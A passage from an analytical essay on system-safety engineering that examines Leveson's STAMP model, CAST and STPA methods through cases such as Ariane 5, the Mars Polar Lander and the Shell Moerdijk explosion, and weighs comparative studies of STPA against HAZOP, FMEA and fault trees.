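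Using two different programs as a safeguard does not guarantee that one will work when the other fails. Lorraine Prokop's NASA study, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which several programs written from one specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. For Ariane 5, the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the new flight path out of the inertial unit's specification, so two teams working from that document would both have lacked the flight path information they needed.

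The missing constraint at the level of the rocket was that the main computer must have usable data on the rocket's attitude (the direction it points) throughout the flight. The board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate and that the alignment software switch off at lift-off.

The board also found that a test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. The full simulations of the flight used software models instead of the real inertial units, partly because engineers already considered the units fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this choice, but saw "a definite risk" in treating equipment as proven because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4.

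### Whether the category holds up

It is hard to say whether Ariane's inertial units failed. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes a "simultaneous failure" of the two. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also writes that they failed, but it calls them "still healthy" when they switched off and remarks that software doesn't fail the way a mechanical system does. Leveson counts the loss as a system accident. Prokop classifies it as a programming error, which is a fair description of an unprotected conversion. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor.

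Leveson defines failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, and ties that function to the component's requirements. Both inertial units stopped telling the rocket which way it was pointing, which most people would say was their function. But the units did what their written requirements specified, so by Leveson's definition they did not fail. That conclusion depends on the requirements, which omitted the rocket's flight path.

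Whether the Mars lander's software failed depends on which of two documents it is judged against. The software met its own specification, but not the requirement for the whole lander, which was to ignore the sensors until 40 metres. If that height limit had been copied into the software's specification, the same code would have counted as a failed component, and the lander would have crashed in the same way.

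A sceptic could also count a wrong requirement as a failure by whoever wrote it, since engineers are components in the broad sense. That reasonably describes the lander project, where somebody did not carry a requirement from one document to the next. It fits Ariane less well, because no one made a copying error and all the partners agreed on what to leave out. Calling that a failure too would require a specification such as "write requirements that never lead to a loss". "Failure" would then mean little more than "loss", and nobody could test an engineer or a valve against such a specification without building the whole system.

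Whether a component failed also depends on where an investigator draws the boundaries between components. Neither inertial unit failed on its own, but if the two units and the main computer count as one component, specified to keep the rocket on its path, that component failed after 37 seconds. Dividing a system into smaller components can leave none that failed. A valve that jams in hot weather has failed, but its stem and sleeve may each match their drawings and jam only because they expand at different rates.

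Whether an accident is a "component interaction accident" depends on how the system's parts are listed and specified. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count such accidents. It is less serious for an engineer on a particular project, which usually has such a list.

Leveson can also reply that the remedy differs, whatever the label. Engineers deal with failures by making the part stronger, fitting a spare or replacing it sooner. These remedies can prevent an accident only if it would not have happened had every component done exactly what its specification required. The 737 MAX crashes would not have happened, because the sensors would have given true readings. Ariane 5 would still have broken up and, if the board's reconstruction is right, the Mars lander would still have crashed. The English reactor would have survived that batch, but not a later one in which a real fault occurred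 at the same point. Where the loss would still have happened, somebody has to change a specification or the design, and money spent on better parts is wasted.

This reply seems to me persuasive enough to keep the category.

The argument that safety is a property of the whole system has a limit, because the repair often belongs inside a single component. One line of code would have saved the Mars Polar Lander, and protecting one more numerical conversion against overflow would have saved Ariane 5. But to see the need for those changes, the programmers had to know how the lander's legs would bounce when they deployed and how Ariane 5's flight path would differ from Ariane 4's.

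### How common such accidents are

Leveson writes that component interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. Nobody seems to have a good count of these accidents, and the closest evidence concerns software.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Lutz studied 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 209 of them, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

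In about half of the safety-related faults (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. Many of these would count as component failures under a strict definition, because the software did not meet its requirements. However, the human mistake behind them was mostly a misunderstanding of the requirements, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, a requirement was missing. Where software interacted wrongly with other parts of the system, the usual cause was poor communication between teams, and seldom within one. The Mars lander closely fits that pattern, because the people who knew about the legs and the people who wrote the code did not share what they knew with each other.

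Prokop studied 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. Seven killed people, 19 led to the loss of a vehicle or a whole mission, and eight more ended a mission early. The software produced wrong output in 85 percent of the incidents and no output in the rest. In 40 percent, the problem was missing code, due to a missing requirement or a situation nobody had anticipated. Only 16 percent involved traditional programming errors.

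Prokop classifies the Mars lander accident as a case of missing code and Ariane 5 as a programming error, though Leveson treats them as the same type of accident. The 40 percent figure therefore does not measure the share of component interaction accidents. Prokop also classified the incidents in hindsight, and the NASA teams collected only incidents in which software had behaved unexpectedly, so the figures cannot show what share of all accidents happen without a component failure.

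## The STAMP model of safety as control

Engineers on the English reactor, the Mars lander and Ariane 5 missed or lost a rule that the whole system needed. Leveson built STAMP around such rules, which she calls safety constraints. A safety constraint is a limit on a system's behaviour that someone or something must enforce to keep the system out of hazardous states. In STAMP, losses happen when enforcement is too weak to cope with a broken part, a bad interaction between working parts or an outside disturbance.

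### Constraints and control loops

Engineers have to translate a constraint on the whole system into constraints on its parts. For the English reactor, Leveson starts from the rule that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. From this she derives the requirement that the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Her rule is slightly too weak because it doesn't specify how much water is enough. On the day of the accident, water was flowing but too slowly, so a computer could have followed the rule and still let the reactor overheat.

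A feedback loop enforces the constraint. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it and a way to observe its state.

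In the small plant, the goal is to keep the liquid below the rim, the control action is closing the valve, and the feedback is the sensor reading. The controller's process model contains only the current level and an assumption, implicit in the position of the mark, that the liquid arriving while the valve closes will fit below the rim. The bigger pump made that assumption false, so in STAMP's terms the controller now had a wrong process model.

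A person's process model is a mental model. Anyone who supervises automation needs two, one of the process being controlled and one of the automation. The Cali pilots' model of the automation was wrong because they did not know how the flight computer labelled beacons.

Feedback keeps these models up to date, so measurements limit how well a controller can do its job. In an old train cab, the flicker of a pressure gauge showed the driver that the engine valves were moving and that the gauge was still connected. Electrical controls let operators sit further from the machinery, but designers had to decide in advance what the operators would need to see. At Three Mile Island, the panel light showed whether the relief valve was receiving power, but the operators thought it showed the valve's position.

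### Levels of control

Most control loops sit inside larger ones. An operator supervises the plant's computer, managers supervise the operator, and a regulator supervises the company. Each level passes constraints down as laws, budgets or work instructions, and gets back reports, audits and news of accidents. Leveson also counts shared values and habits as control, since they limit what people do, so control in her sense doesn't require everyone to work under strict orders.

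Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, whereas Rasmussen's model covered only operations. Legislators, regulators, insurers and courts are near the top of both. Below them, the development hierarchy runs through company and project managers to the designers, and the operations hierarchy runs through operations managers to the working plant.

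Manufacturers need to tell customers what they assumed about how people would use the product, and customers need to report what actually happens. The designers of implanted pacemakers, for example, assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office while someone programmed the pacemaker. Doctors later began to implant the devices in children, and the old hazard analysis no longer applied.

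The seven explanations of the Cali crash also fit into the hierarchy. The skipped check belongs to the crew, the missing training to the airline, and the lack of a worldwide standard to the bodies that write standards. Leveson reports that a STAMP analysis of the crash includes all seven, each at its own level, so the analyst doesn't have to choose among them.

### How a loop fails

Sometimes nobody has identified a hazard, so there is no constraint to enforce. Even when a constraint exists, the control loop can fail in several ways, which Leveson classified in 2004.

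| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller follows a bad rule (a flawed control algorithm) | The English computer froze the cooling water at a low flow |
| The process model is wrong | The Mars lander's software had stored a touchdown that never happened |
| Feedback is missing, wrong or late | The Three Mile Island light did not show the valve's position |
| The control action does not take effect | A valve sticks open after the controller tells it to close |
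| Controllers conflict, or each relies on the other | Before an Airbus A320 crash at Bangalore, one pilot switched off his flight director and assumed that the other pilot would do the same |

The last flaw is common where the responsibilities of different groups meet. At a steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. The psychologist Jacques Leplat, whose work Leveson cites, found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry happened in areas where two groups worked on the same thing. These areas made up only a small part of the activity.

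One accident can fit several rows. The bigger pump made the small plant's process model wrong, but an engineer could just as well say that "close at the mark" had become a bad rule.

A more serious worry is that the model can fit any accident. Leveson writes that every accident has the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. Nothing could refute this claim, because the loss itself is the evidence of inadequacy. STAMP is better understood as a guide to what investigators should ask than as a theory that an accident could prove wrong, and it should be judged by whether those questions lead to useful findings.

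### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

Leveson's method for asking those questions after an accident is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). The analyst identifies the hazards and constraints, draws the control structure as it was at the time of the accident, and then examines the physical equipment at the bottom. Working upward, the analyst asks what each controller was responsible for, which of its actions or omissions were unsafe, and why they seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst examines factors that span levels, such as communication and change over time, and recommends repairs.

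In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson applied the model to an explosion at a Dutch chemical plant on 3 June 2014. She relied on the Dutch Safety Board's report and had to make assumptions about parts of Shell's management structure.

The plant made ingredients for plastics. In one unit, liquid trickled through two reactors packed with catalyst pellets, which speed up a reaction. Every three or four years, workers replaced the pellets and restarted the unit. They circulated liquid ethylbenzene to wet the pellets, then heated it. Liquid carries heat away, so a dry patch can get very hot.

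That evening the flow to the second reactor was unstable and parts of the catalyst stayed dry. As the unit warmed up, the ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets. The dry patches grew hot enough for a further reaction with copper oxide, which gave off gas. At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and a safety device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The device was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. At about 22:47 the pressure began to climb from 7 bar, and within two minutes it passed the reactor's breaking point, which was at least 93 bar. The reactor exploded, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Burning pellets and the pressure wave hit two people working nearby. Debris landed up to 800 metres away.

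Leveson concludes that no physical control failed before the vessels burst. The relief valves released too little gas because their designers had not planned for pressure to rise so quickly, and there were too few temperature sensors to detect the hot patches. The spray plate above the pellets needed a flow of nitrogen to spread the liquid. Shell's designers had calculated a flow of 475 kilograms an hour, and that night it was 240. After the accident, Shell worked out that the plate needed about 1,700, so operators who met the design figure would still have supplied less than a third of the nitrogen required.

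There is some doubt about whether everything worked. A programmable controller carried out a reset after the gas outlet first closed that night but not after the second closure, and the Dutch investigators could not find out why. In the CAST analysis, Leveson calls for a close examination of the software, but in 2026 she treats the missing reset as a design decision. If the designers meant the reset to happen, a component did fail.

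### What the operators believed

The panel operator and the team leader knew the unit well in normal production, but neither had ever restarted it after a catalyst change. Shell's own safety report required experienced people for the job. Shell had set up the control system for production, so it gave them little help, and they had to balance several interacting flows by hand.

At 21:00 the operator thought the unit was warming too slowly, and about half an hour later he added heat. The screen showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. The design limit was 30°C an hour, but the work instructions left it out, and the staff had agreed on 50. Alarms sounded throughout the shift, but the operators took them as normal because earlier restarts had also been unsteady.

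*Moerdijk Explosion*, a summary of the official findings by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, includes the finding that the operators missed opportunities to stabilise or halt the process. Shell did train its operators to stabilise, slow down and stop when a process passed its limits, but Leveson replies that the instructions omitted some of those limits and got others wrong. Shell's policy also allowed operators not to respond to an alarm during a start-up if there was no danger. To judge the danger, they would have needed to know about a reaction that everyone at Shell thought impossible.

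This explains well why the operators ignored the alarms and added heat, but less well why nobody reopened the gas outlet the second time. Leveson lists possible reasons, such as distraction or a message lost in a long list, but leaves the question open. The operators also didn't use their manual trip switches.

### A catalyst that met its specification

The belief that ethylbenzene was harmless went back to 1977, when Shell heated it to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and saw no reaction. Between 1999 and 2000 Shell compared catalysts from three manufacturers and chose a new one. It tested them mainly for normal production and without ethylbenzene, so the tests could not have revealed the reaction. Nobody repeated the 1977 test with the new catalyst, though Leveson's later statement that nobody did any further testing is too strong.

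In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, and the new pellets contained considerably more hexavalent chromium compounds. It did not point this out to Shell, because the pellets still met the agreed specification. A careful reader could have deduced the change from the safety information sheet. When Shell screened the catalyst for risks in 2014, staff assumed that its properties had not changed and ordered no laboratory tests.

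The catalyst shows how a component can meet its specification and still be dangerous in new surroundings. Shell's management of change procedure required people to assess the risk of an alteration before making it, but Shell applied it to neither the catalyst nor the work instructions. Operators found the designers' manual too hard to understand, so they based the 2014 instructions on the 2011 version, which colleagues had based on the 2007 version. Over the years, people had removed the heating limit and the nitrogen flow from the instructions to keep them short, a small example of the gradual migration toward danger that Rasmussen described.

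Shell had two warnings. In 1999, a month after the plant first started up, a reaction ran out of control. Shell added temperature sensors but continued to assert that a runaway was impossible. In 2010, during the same heating phase, a similar unit at Nanhai in China got hundreds of degrees hotter than the designers had thought possible. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. Nanhai escaped an explosion partly because its operators had opened the gas outlet in time and had circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it, compared with about 45 minutes at Moerdijk.

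Several groups, including the designers, the safety staff and the people who approved the instructions, could have caught the error, but they all held the same false belief about ethylbenzene. Another reviewer with that belief would not have helped, just as Ariane 5's second inertial unit did not help, since it ran the same program as the first.

### What the inspectors saw

Dutch inspectors mostly checked whether a company had a sound safety management system and followed it. They expected the company to find its own technical hazards. Moerdijk ranked highest for risk among the 72 companies in its province under the major-accident rules, but it scored well for management, with one recorded violation between 2010 and 2014. A good score could reduce a company's inspection days.

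This arrangement weakens feedback because inspectors visit a company less often when they think well of it, and so have less chance of discovering that they are wrong. In five years, they only once examined how Shell's Moerdijk plant identified hazards, rated it "moderate" and did not check whether it had improved. Even without knowing any chemistry, they could have noticed that Shell was breaking its own rules on work instructions and staffing.

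Leveson's final diagram shows flaws in nearly every link of the control structure. That may well be accurate, but Shell can't tell from it what to fix first. Leveson wrote in 2004 that a STAMP model makes it easy to rank recommendations, yet the Moerdijk analysis lists dozens of them by department, with no order of importance. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer had the same problem with their graph of the Cali crash.

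It is also hard to tell how much CAST added. Leveson says that her recommendations resemble the Dutch Safety Board's, though hers are more extensive, and she praises the Board's report as much better than most. She did her analysis for a European Union exercise. The Joint Research Centre (2018) records that investigators in the exercise also tried other methods on the same explosion, including AcciMap, which is based on Rasmussen's model. CAST's most visible contribution was a long list of questions that the official report had not answered, such as why Shell had chosen inexperienced operators for the restart.

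### Risk without probabilities

Engineers usually define risk by how likely a loss is and how bad it would be. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the possible accidents, estimate a probability pᵢ and a loss Lᵢ for each, and often add up the products:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

Leveson defines risk in STAMP by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints. A plant with weak controls is at high risk, even if it has gone a long time without an accident.

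The Moerdijk explosion shows why she wants the change. Shell's safety staff carried out dozens of quantitative risk analyses for the plant, but none covered the unit that exploded. They knew an ethylbenzene explosion would be enormous but thought it too unlikely to include. An accident left out of the analysis adds nothing to the calculated risk, so the total can look precise and be badly wrong.

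But giving up probabilities makes it harder to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose an overflow in the small plant does $50,000 of damage. With the earlier estimate of two overflows in 10,000 fillings, the expected loss is $10 a filling. A second valve cuts this to about $5, so a plant that fills its tank 1,000 times a year would save about $5,000 a year, which it can compare with the price of the valve. A STAMP analyst can say that the valve strengthens control over the liquid, and also that the bigger pump would defeat it, which the fault tree didn't show. But "power of the controls" has no unit, so the analyst can't say whether the valve is worth buying, or when the plant is safe enough to stop spending.

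Probability estimates can also be checked. If the plant was estimated to overflow twice in 10,000 fillings and it overflows 50 times, the estimate was wrong. It is much less clear what record would show that somebody had overrated a control's strength.

Defenders of probability have a further argument. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) call probabilistic analysis the predominant way of handling uncertainty in risk analysis, and distinguish two kinds. One is random variation, such as how often valves stick, which they consider probability perfectly suited to describe. The other is lack of knowledge, which analysts express as a degree of belief. On this view an engineer who is unsure of a model can include the doubt in the calculation. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an explosion at one in a million per restart, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis has overlooked something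 that makes it one in a thousand. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

In 2004, Leveson argued that attempts to extend probabilistic assessment to software, management and complicated human decisions had been disappointing, and called that path a "dead end". Her main reason is that the methods treat errors as random and independent to keep the mathematics manageable. At the Macondo well, managers under pressure to save time and money put off replacing the batteries in the blowout preventer. The delay was a decision rather than a random error, and the same pressure could weaken several safeguards at once. In *Safety-III*, she adds that the accuracy of probabilistic estimates is controversial for today's complex systems.

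Her objection is a strong one against false precision. Someone has to estimate the 1 percent in the calculation above, and the staff at Moerdijk would have put it far lower, since investigators found that they considered the explosion unimaginable. But people still have to choose between repairs, and choosing without numbers still involves a less visible guess about likelihood.

Leveson recommends that engineers, instead of estimating probabilities, write down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and watch for signs that one has stopped being true. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, checking the composition of each new batch of catalyst would have provided such a sign, but Shell relied mainly on the number of leaks, which had been falling. Watching assumptions is good practice whatever one thinks of probability, although a large plant has thousands of them and someone must still decide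 which to watch most closely.

Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) conclude in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems* that STAMP can reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but that decisions about risk also need other methods. An engineer could use STAMP to identify which accidents to consider, and then assign probabilities where data support them.

### Hollnagel's alternative

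Bjerga and his colleagues reached the same conclusion about the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a rival systems approach from the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. A FRAM analyst describes the functions that people and machines perform, such as "heat the liquid" or "adjust the flow", and how each depends on the others. The analyst then asks how each function varies on an ordinary day. People work a little early or late, or improvise when a tool is missing. Usually these variations cancel out or do no harm, but sometimes they reinforce one another and produce a large effect, which Hollnagel compares to resonance.

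STAMP starts from the limits a system must not cross, while FRAM starts from how work normally varies. Hollnagel regards variability as inevitable and often useful, because people adapt to conditions that procedures don't cover. Leveson agrees that people usually vary their work for good reasons. She thinks variation matters for safety only when it crosses a safe boundary, and wants designers to build systems that stay safe even when it does.

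She also criticizes Hollnagel's broader proposal, Safety-II, which defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. Meeting a daily quota counts as something going right, but a chemical plant can do that while poisoning a river. She argues that studying success shows only that a practice was safe under the conditions encountered so far.

Moerdijk supports part of each view. A FRAM analyst who watched earlier restarts would probably have noticed how much the operators had to improvise and how far the work had moved from the designers' manual. But those restarts had also taught the operators to regard fluctuating flows as harmless. A STAMP analyst would have started from the constraint that no reaction may run out of control, and asked what prevented a runaway reaction during heating. Shell would have cited the 1977 test, and the analyst would still have needed to ask whether the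 catalyst was the same.

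## How STPA finds hazards, and how well it works

Leveson's method for asking such questions before an accident is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and work out why a controller might take them. They can start while the design is still rough, whereas the older methods need a fairly detailed one.

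John Thomas, who develops STPA with Leveson at MIT, wanted a version precise enough for a computer to do part of the analysis. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) explains this version using the example of a train's automatic door.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The losses are that someone falls out of the train, that a closing door hits someone, and that people cannot escape in an emergency. Thomas lists three hazards that could lead to them:

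- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- The doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform. Thomas also puts opening the doors of a moving train under this heading.
- Passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency.

The list of hazards limits what the analysts can find later. Doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop would annoy passengers, but Thomas does not count this as hazardous because it leads to none of the three hazards. A railway that regards missed stops as a loss would have to add them to the list.

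In the control structure, a computer called the door controller sends commands to an actuator, which moves the door. Sensors report to the controller where the door is, whether someone is in the doorway, whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform and whether there is an emergency. Thomas uses the hazards to work out what information the controller needs. Opening the doors of a moving train is dangerous, so a controller that can't detect whether the train is moving can't be safe, however well it is programmed.

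### Unsafe control actions

The door controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. It can go wrong by giving a command when it shouldn't, failing to give one when it should, giving one too early or too late, or ending one too soon or too late. For example, giving the "close" command is unsafe while someone is in the doorway, and failing to give it is unsafe when the train is about to leave.

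Thomas describes an unsafe control action with four items, (S, T, CA, C). S is the controller, T is whether it gives or withholds the command, CA is the control action and C is the context. A context is a combination of conditions, such as "the train is stopped" and "there is an emergency", with no more than one condition for each variable. One unsafe control action is

(door controller, gives, "open", the train is moving).

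A combination belongs on the list only if it causes at least one of the hazards.

Three yes-or-no variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Thomas merges contexts where a variable makes no difference, but the full table for "open" is short enough to write out.

| Moving? | Aligned with platform? | Emergency? | Giving "open" | Withholding "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
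| Yes | Yes | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Yes | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| No | Yes | No | Not hazardous | Not hazardous |
| No | No | Yes | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| No | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |

Engineers turn a hazardous cell into a safety constraint by reversing it. Two constraints cover six of the seven hazardous cells:

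- The door controller must not give "open" while the train is moving.
- The door controller must give "open" when the train is stopped and there is an emergency.

The remaining cell is the train that has stopped away from a platform with no emergency, where the doors must stay shut.

A safe program exists only if the constraints do not contradict one another. Write G(C) if giving the command in context C causes a hazard, W(C) if withholding it does, and R(C) if the program gives it. In every context the program must satisfy

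G(C) ⇒ not R(C)

W(C) ⇒ R(C)

and it cannot do so where G(C) and W(C) are both true. No row of the table has this problem, but only because Thomas assumes that passengers on a moving train can escape a fire by walking into the next carriage. If they can't, shut doors trap them and open doors let them fall out. No programmer could solve that, so the engineers would have to change the train, perhaps by adding doors between the carriages.

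At an ordinary platform stop, neither opening the doors nor keeping them closed is hazardous. A train whose doors opened only in an emergency would therefore satisfy all the safety constraints. Thomas adds requirements about the train's purpose separately and checks them against the safety constraints in the same way.

A computer can generate the combinations. Four commands, each given or withheld in eight contexts, make 64 combinations, and the engineers then remove the harmless ones. The door example is simple enough to do by hand, but Thomas reports that engineers working on spacecraft, air traffic and missile defence have used the approach to find safety requirements that nobody had considered during normal development.

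People still have to judge each cell, and it is easy to make mistakes even in this example. When Thomas considers withholding "open", he adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway. Suppose a train has stopped short of the platform and its doors are closing on a passenger. Thomas's tables imply that the controller must not open the doors, but his description of the finished specification requires the controller to open them whenever they are closing on a person and the train is stopped. Either choice could hurt someone. The consistency check should catch this kind of conflict, but the tables do not reveal it because they treat the doorway as irrelevant away from a platform.

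### Loss scenarios

Analysts then look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen or how a safe command could fail to take effect. In Thomas's example, a controller closes the doors on a passenger because it wrongly registers the doorway as clear. The sensor may have failed, its signal may have arrived late, or the designers may never have provided a sensor.

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a set of workshop slides, sort scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble lies. If the doors stay shut on a stopped train that is on fire, the classes might look like this:

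- **Controller behaviour:** The controller has correct information about the fire, but its program opens the doors only at platforms.
- **Feedback:** The controller has no information about the fire, because the designers connected the smoke detector only to the driver's cab.
- **Control path:** The controller gives the command, but the fire has burnt through the cable to the actuator.
- **Controlled process:** The actuator receives the command, but the door frame has bent and the door jams.

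The burnt cable and the bent frame are failures that a fault tree could include. In the other two cases, every component may be meeting its specification.

Analysts can make a scenario more specific. For example, the controller might detect movement from a wheel's rotation. On icy rails, a wheel can spin under power while the train stands still. The controller then registers a moving train, so if a fire breaks out, the doors stay shut, as the constraint on moving trains requires. The designers could prevent this by also measuring speed with radar, or by giving passengers a handle that releases the doors.

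Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, describe a real accident with a similar cause. An aircraft landed on a very wet runway and its wheels slid on the water. The software relied partly on wheel speed to detect a landing, so it did not detect this one and blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. The designers had included the block to keep pilots from using the reversers in the air.

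### The fertilizer plant

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the evaluations, STPA users found every cause that users of older methods had found, and many more, at much lower cost.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and co-authors, including Thomas, the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. It examined a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which was run partly by automation and partly by people. A HAZOP team whose leaders had decades of experience analysed the system before it went into operation, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, controls and conditions such as "no flow".

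The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the HAZOP team had missed a requirement. A valve supplying seal gas had to close whenever the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically.

A team of experienced STPA users then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. They used only information available before the plant started operating, although they could ask questions that arose from their analysis. Leveson gives no exact numbers, but this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant.

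Both teams found physical problems, such as blocked valves. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the repairs the plant later made. The HAZOP team also paid too little attention to missing logic in the automation, to operators' mistaken assumptions about it, and to controllers whose commands could conflict. For example, one condition could both trigger an automatic shutdown downstream and lead an operator to open a valve.

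The result is impressive for a small team, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. By Leveson's account, the HAZOP team had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team began, so STPA could not do worse on this point. A second HAZOP team might also have found the missing requirement. A fairer test would use several plants, chosen without regard to what anyone had missed, and give each one to new teams for both methods. One of the study's authors also develops STPA. Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so we can't tell how many unnecessary ones the plant's engineers would have had to work through.

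### Twenty-one students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

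| Method | Share of the requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share of requirements "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that somebody found. Their figure seems to measure only the length of each group's list relative to the three lists combined, because the three averages add up to exactly 100 percent. The sum would be higher if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. The students using STPA wrote the longest lists, but the experiment does not show how many real hazards they missed.

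The shares of types are more informative, since a group could not raise them by listing many similar requirements. By this measure, STPA did much better than fault trees but only slightly better than FMEA. Each average rests on just three analyses, so one unusually good analysis could have changed the order.

STPA also took about a third longer than fault trees, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. The difference might have been larger without the two-hour limit, because the STPA groups used nearly all of that time. Experienced analysts may well be faster. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

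This comparison was more independent than the fertilizer study, but not completely independent, because the research group in Stuttgart included a student who was developing software for STPA.

### Two analysts and one car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, noted that most earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one of those comparisons, which examined a new air traffic procedure, STPA users identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses.

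Sulaman and colleagues studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver does not respond. One of the researchers analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another used FMEA, without looking at the STPA results, and found 21. The two analyses took about the same time.

The researchers counted 13 hazards that both analysts found, 9 that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found. But two of the broader STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards. If each match counts once, both analysts found 11 hazards, the STPA analyst alone found another 11, and the FMEA analyst alone found 8.

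By either count, the STPA analyst missed eight hazards that the FMEA analyst found. One, which the FMEA analyst ranked among the highest risks, was that the driver's manual brakes do not take over when automatic braking fails. Another was that an attacker feeds the system false measurements. Sulaman and colleagues published these results about three months before the handbook appeared with its claim that STPA users had found everything in all the evaluations.

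The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by comparing two catches. With each match counted once, the FMEA analyst had 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of them, or 58 percent. If the STPA analyst found the same share of all the hazards in the system, then

total number of hazards ≈ 22 ÷ (11/19) = 38.

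The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, which leaves about eight that neither found. This estimate is rough, because the true number is higher if some hazards are hard for everyone to see and lower if the two methods lead analysts to different kinds of hazard.

The STPA analyst gave more detailed causes and found interaction hazards that the FMEA analyst missed. But each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The STPA analyst had at most five years of experience in the field, compared with about twenty for the FMEA analyst. Sulaman and colleagues sensibly conclude that the methods complement each other.

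*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* is more favourable to STPA, ranking it above functional hazard analysis, another method engineers often recommend for software-heavy systems.

### Software at Google

Theo Klein and Garrett Holthaus of Google, who wrote the 2026 slides with Thomas, include lost revenue and lost trust in their list of losses, along with injury. One of their hazards is an online service that users cannot reach. When a new version of a program causes errors, an engineer can order a "rollback" to the previous version. In one of their scenarios, an engineer has already applied an emergency fix by hand. The rollback software detects that the running program no longer matches its records and blocks the rollback to protect the fix. The rollback and the check that blocks it are both sensible features, but together they keep the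 faulty version running.

Thomas and colleagues report that STPA users at Google found seven critical flaws, in 26 hours of engineers' time, in a design that other staff had already approved for release. Thomas and colleagues say the analysis prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region. But they had no comparison group, and good engineers might find several flaws in 26 hours with another method, or with none.

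They also write that STPA users have several times identified a flaw weeks before it caused a major outage. This is better evidence because the outages really happened, although it also means that nobody fixed those flaws in time. It would be more useful to know how many of the flaws on the same lists never caused trouble.

All these researchers counted hazards, requirements or flaws. None measured whether organizations that use STPA have fewer accidents. The evidence is good enough to justify adding STPA to a safety programme, especially to analyse software and the people who supervise automation, but not to justify dropping FMEA or HAZOP.

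### Different analysts, different models

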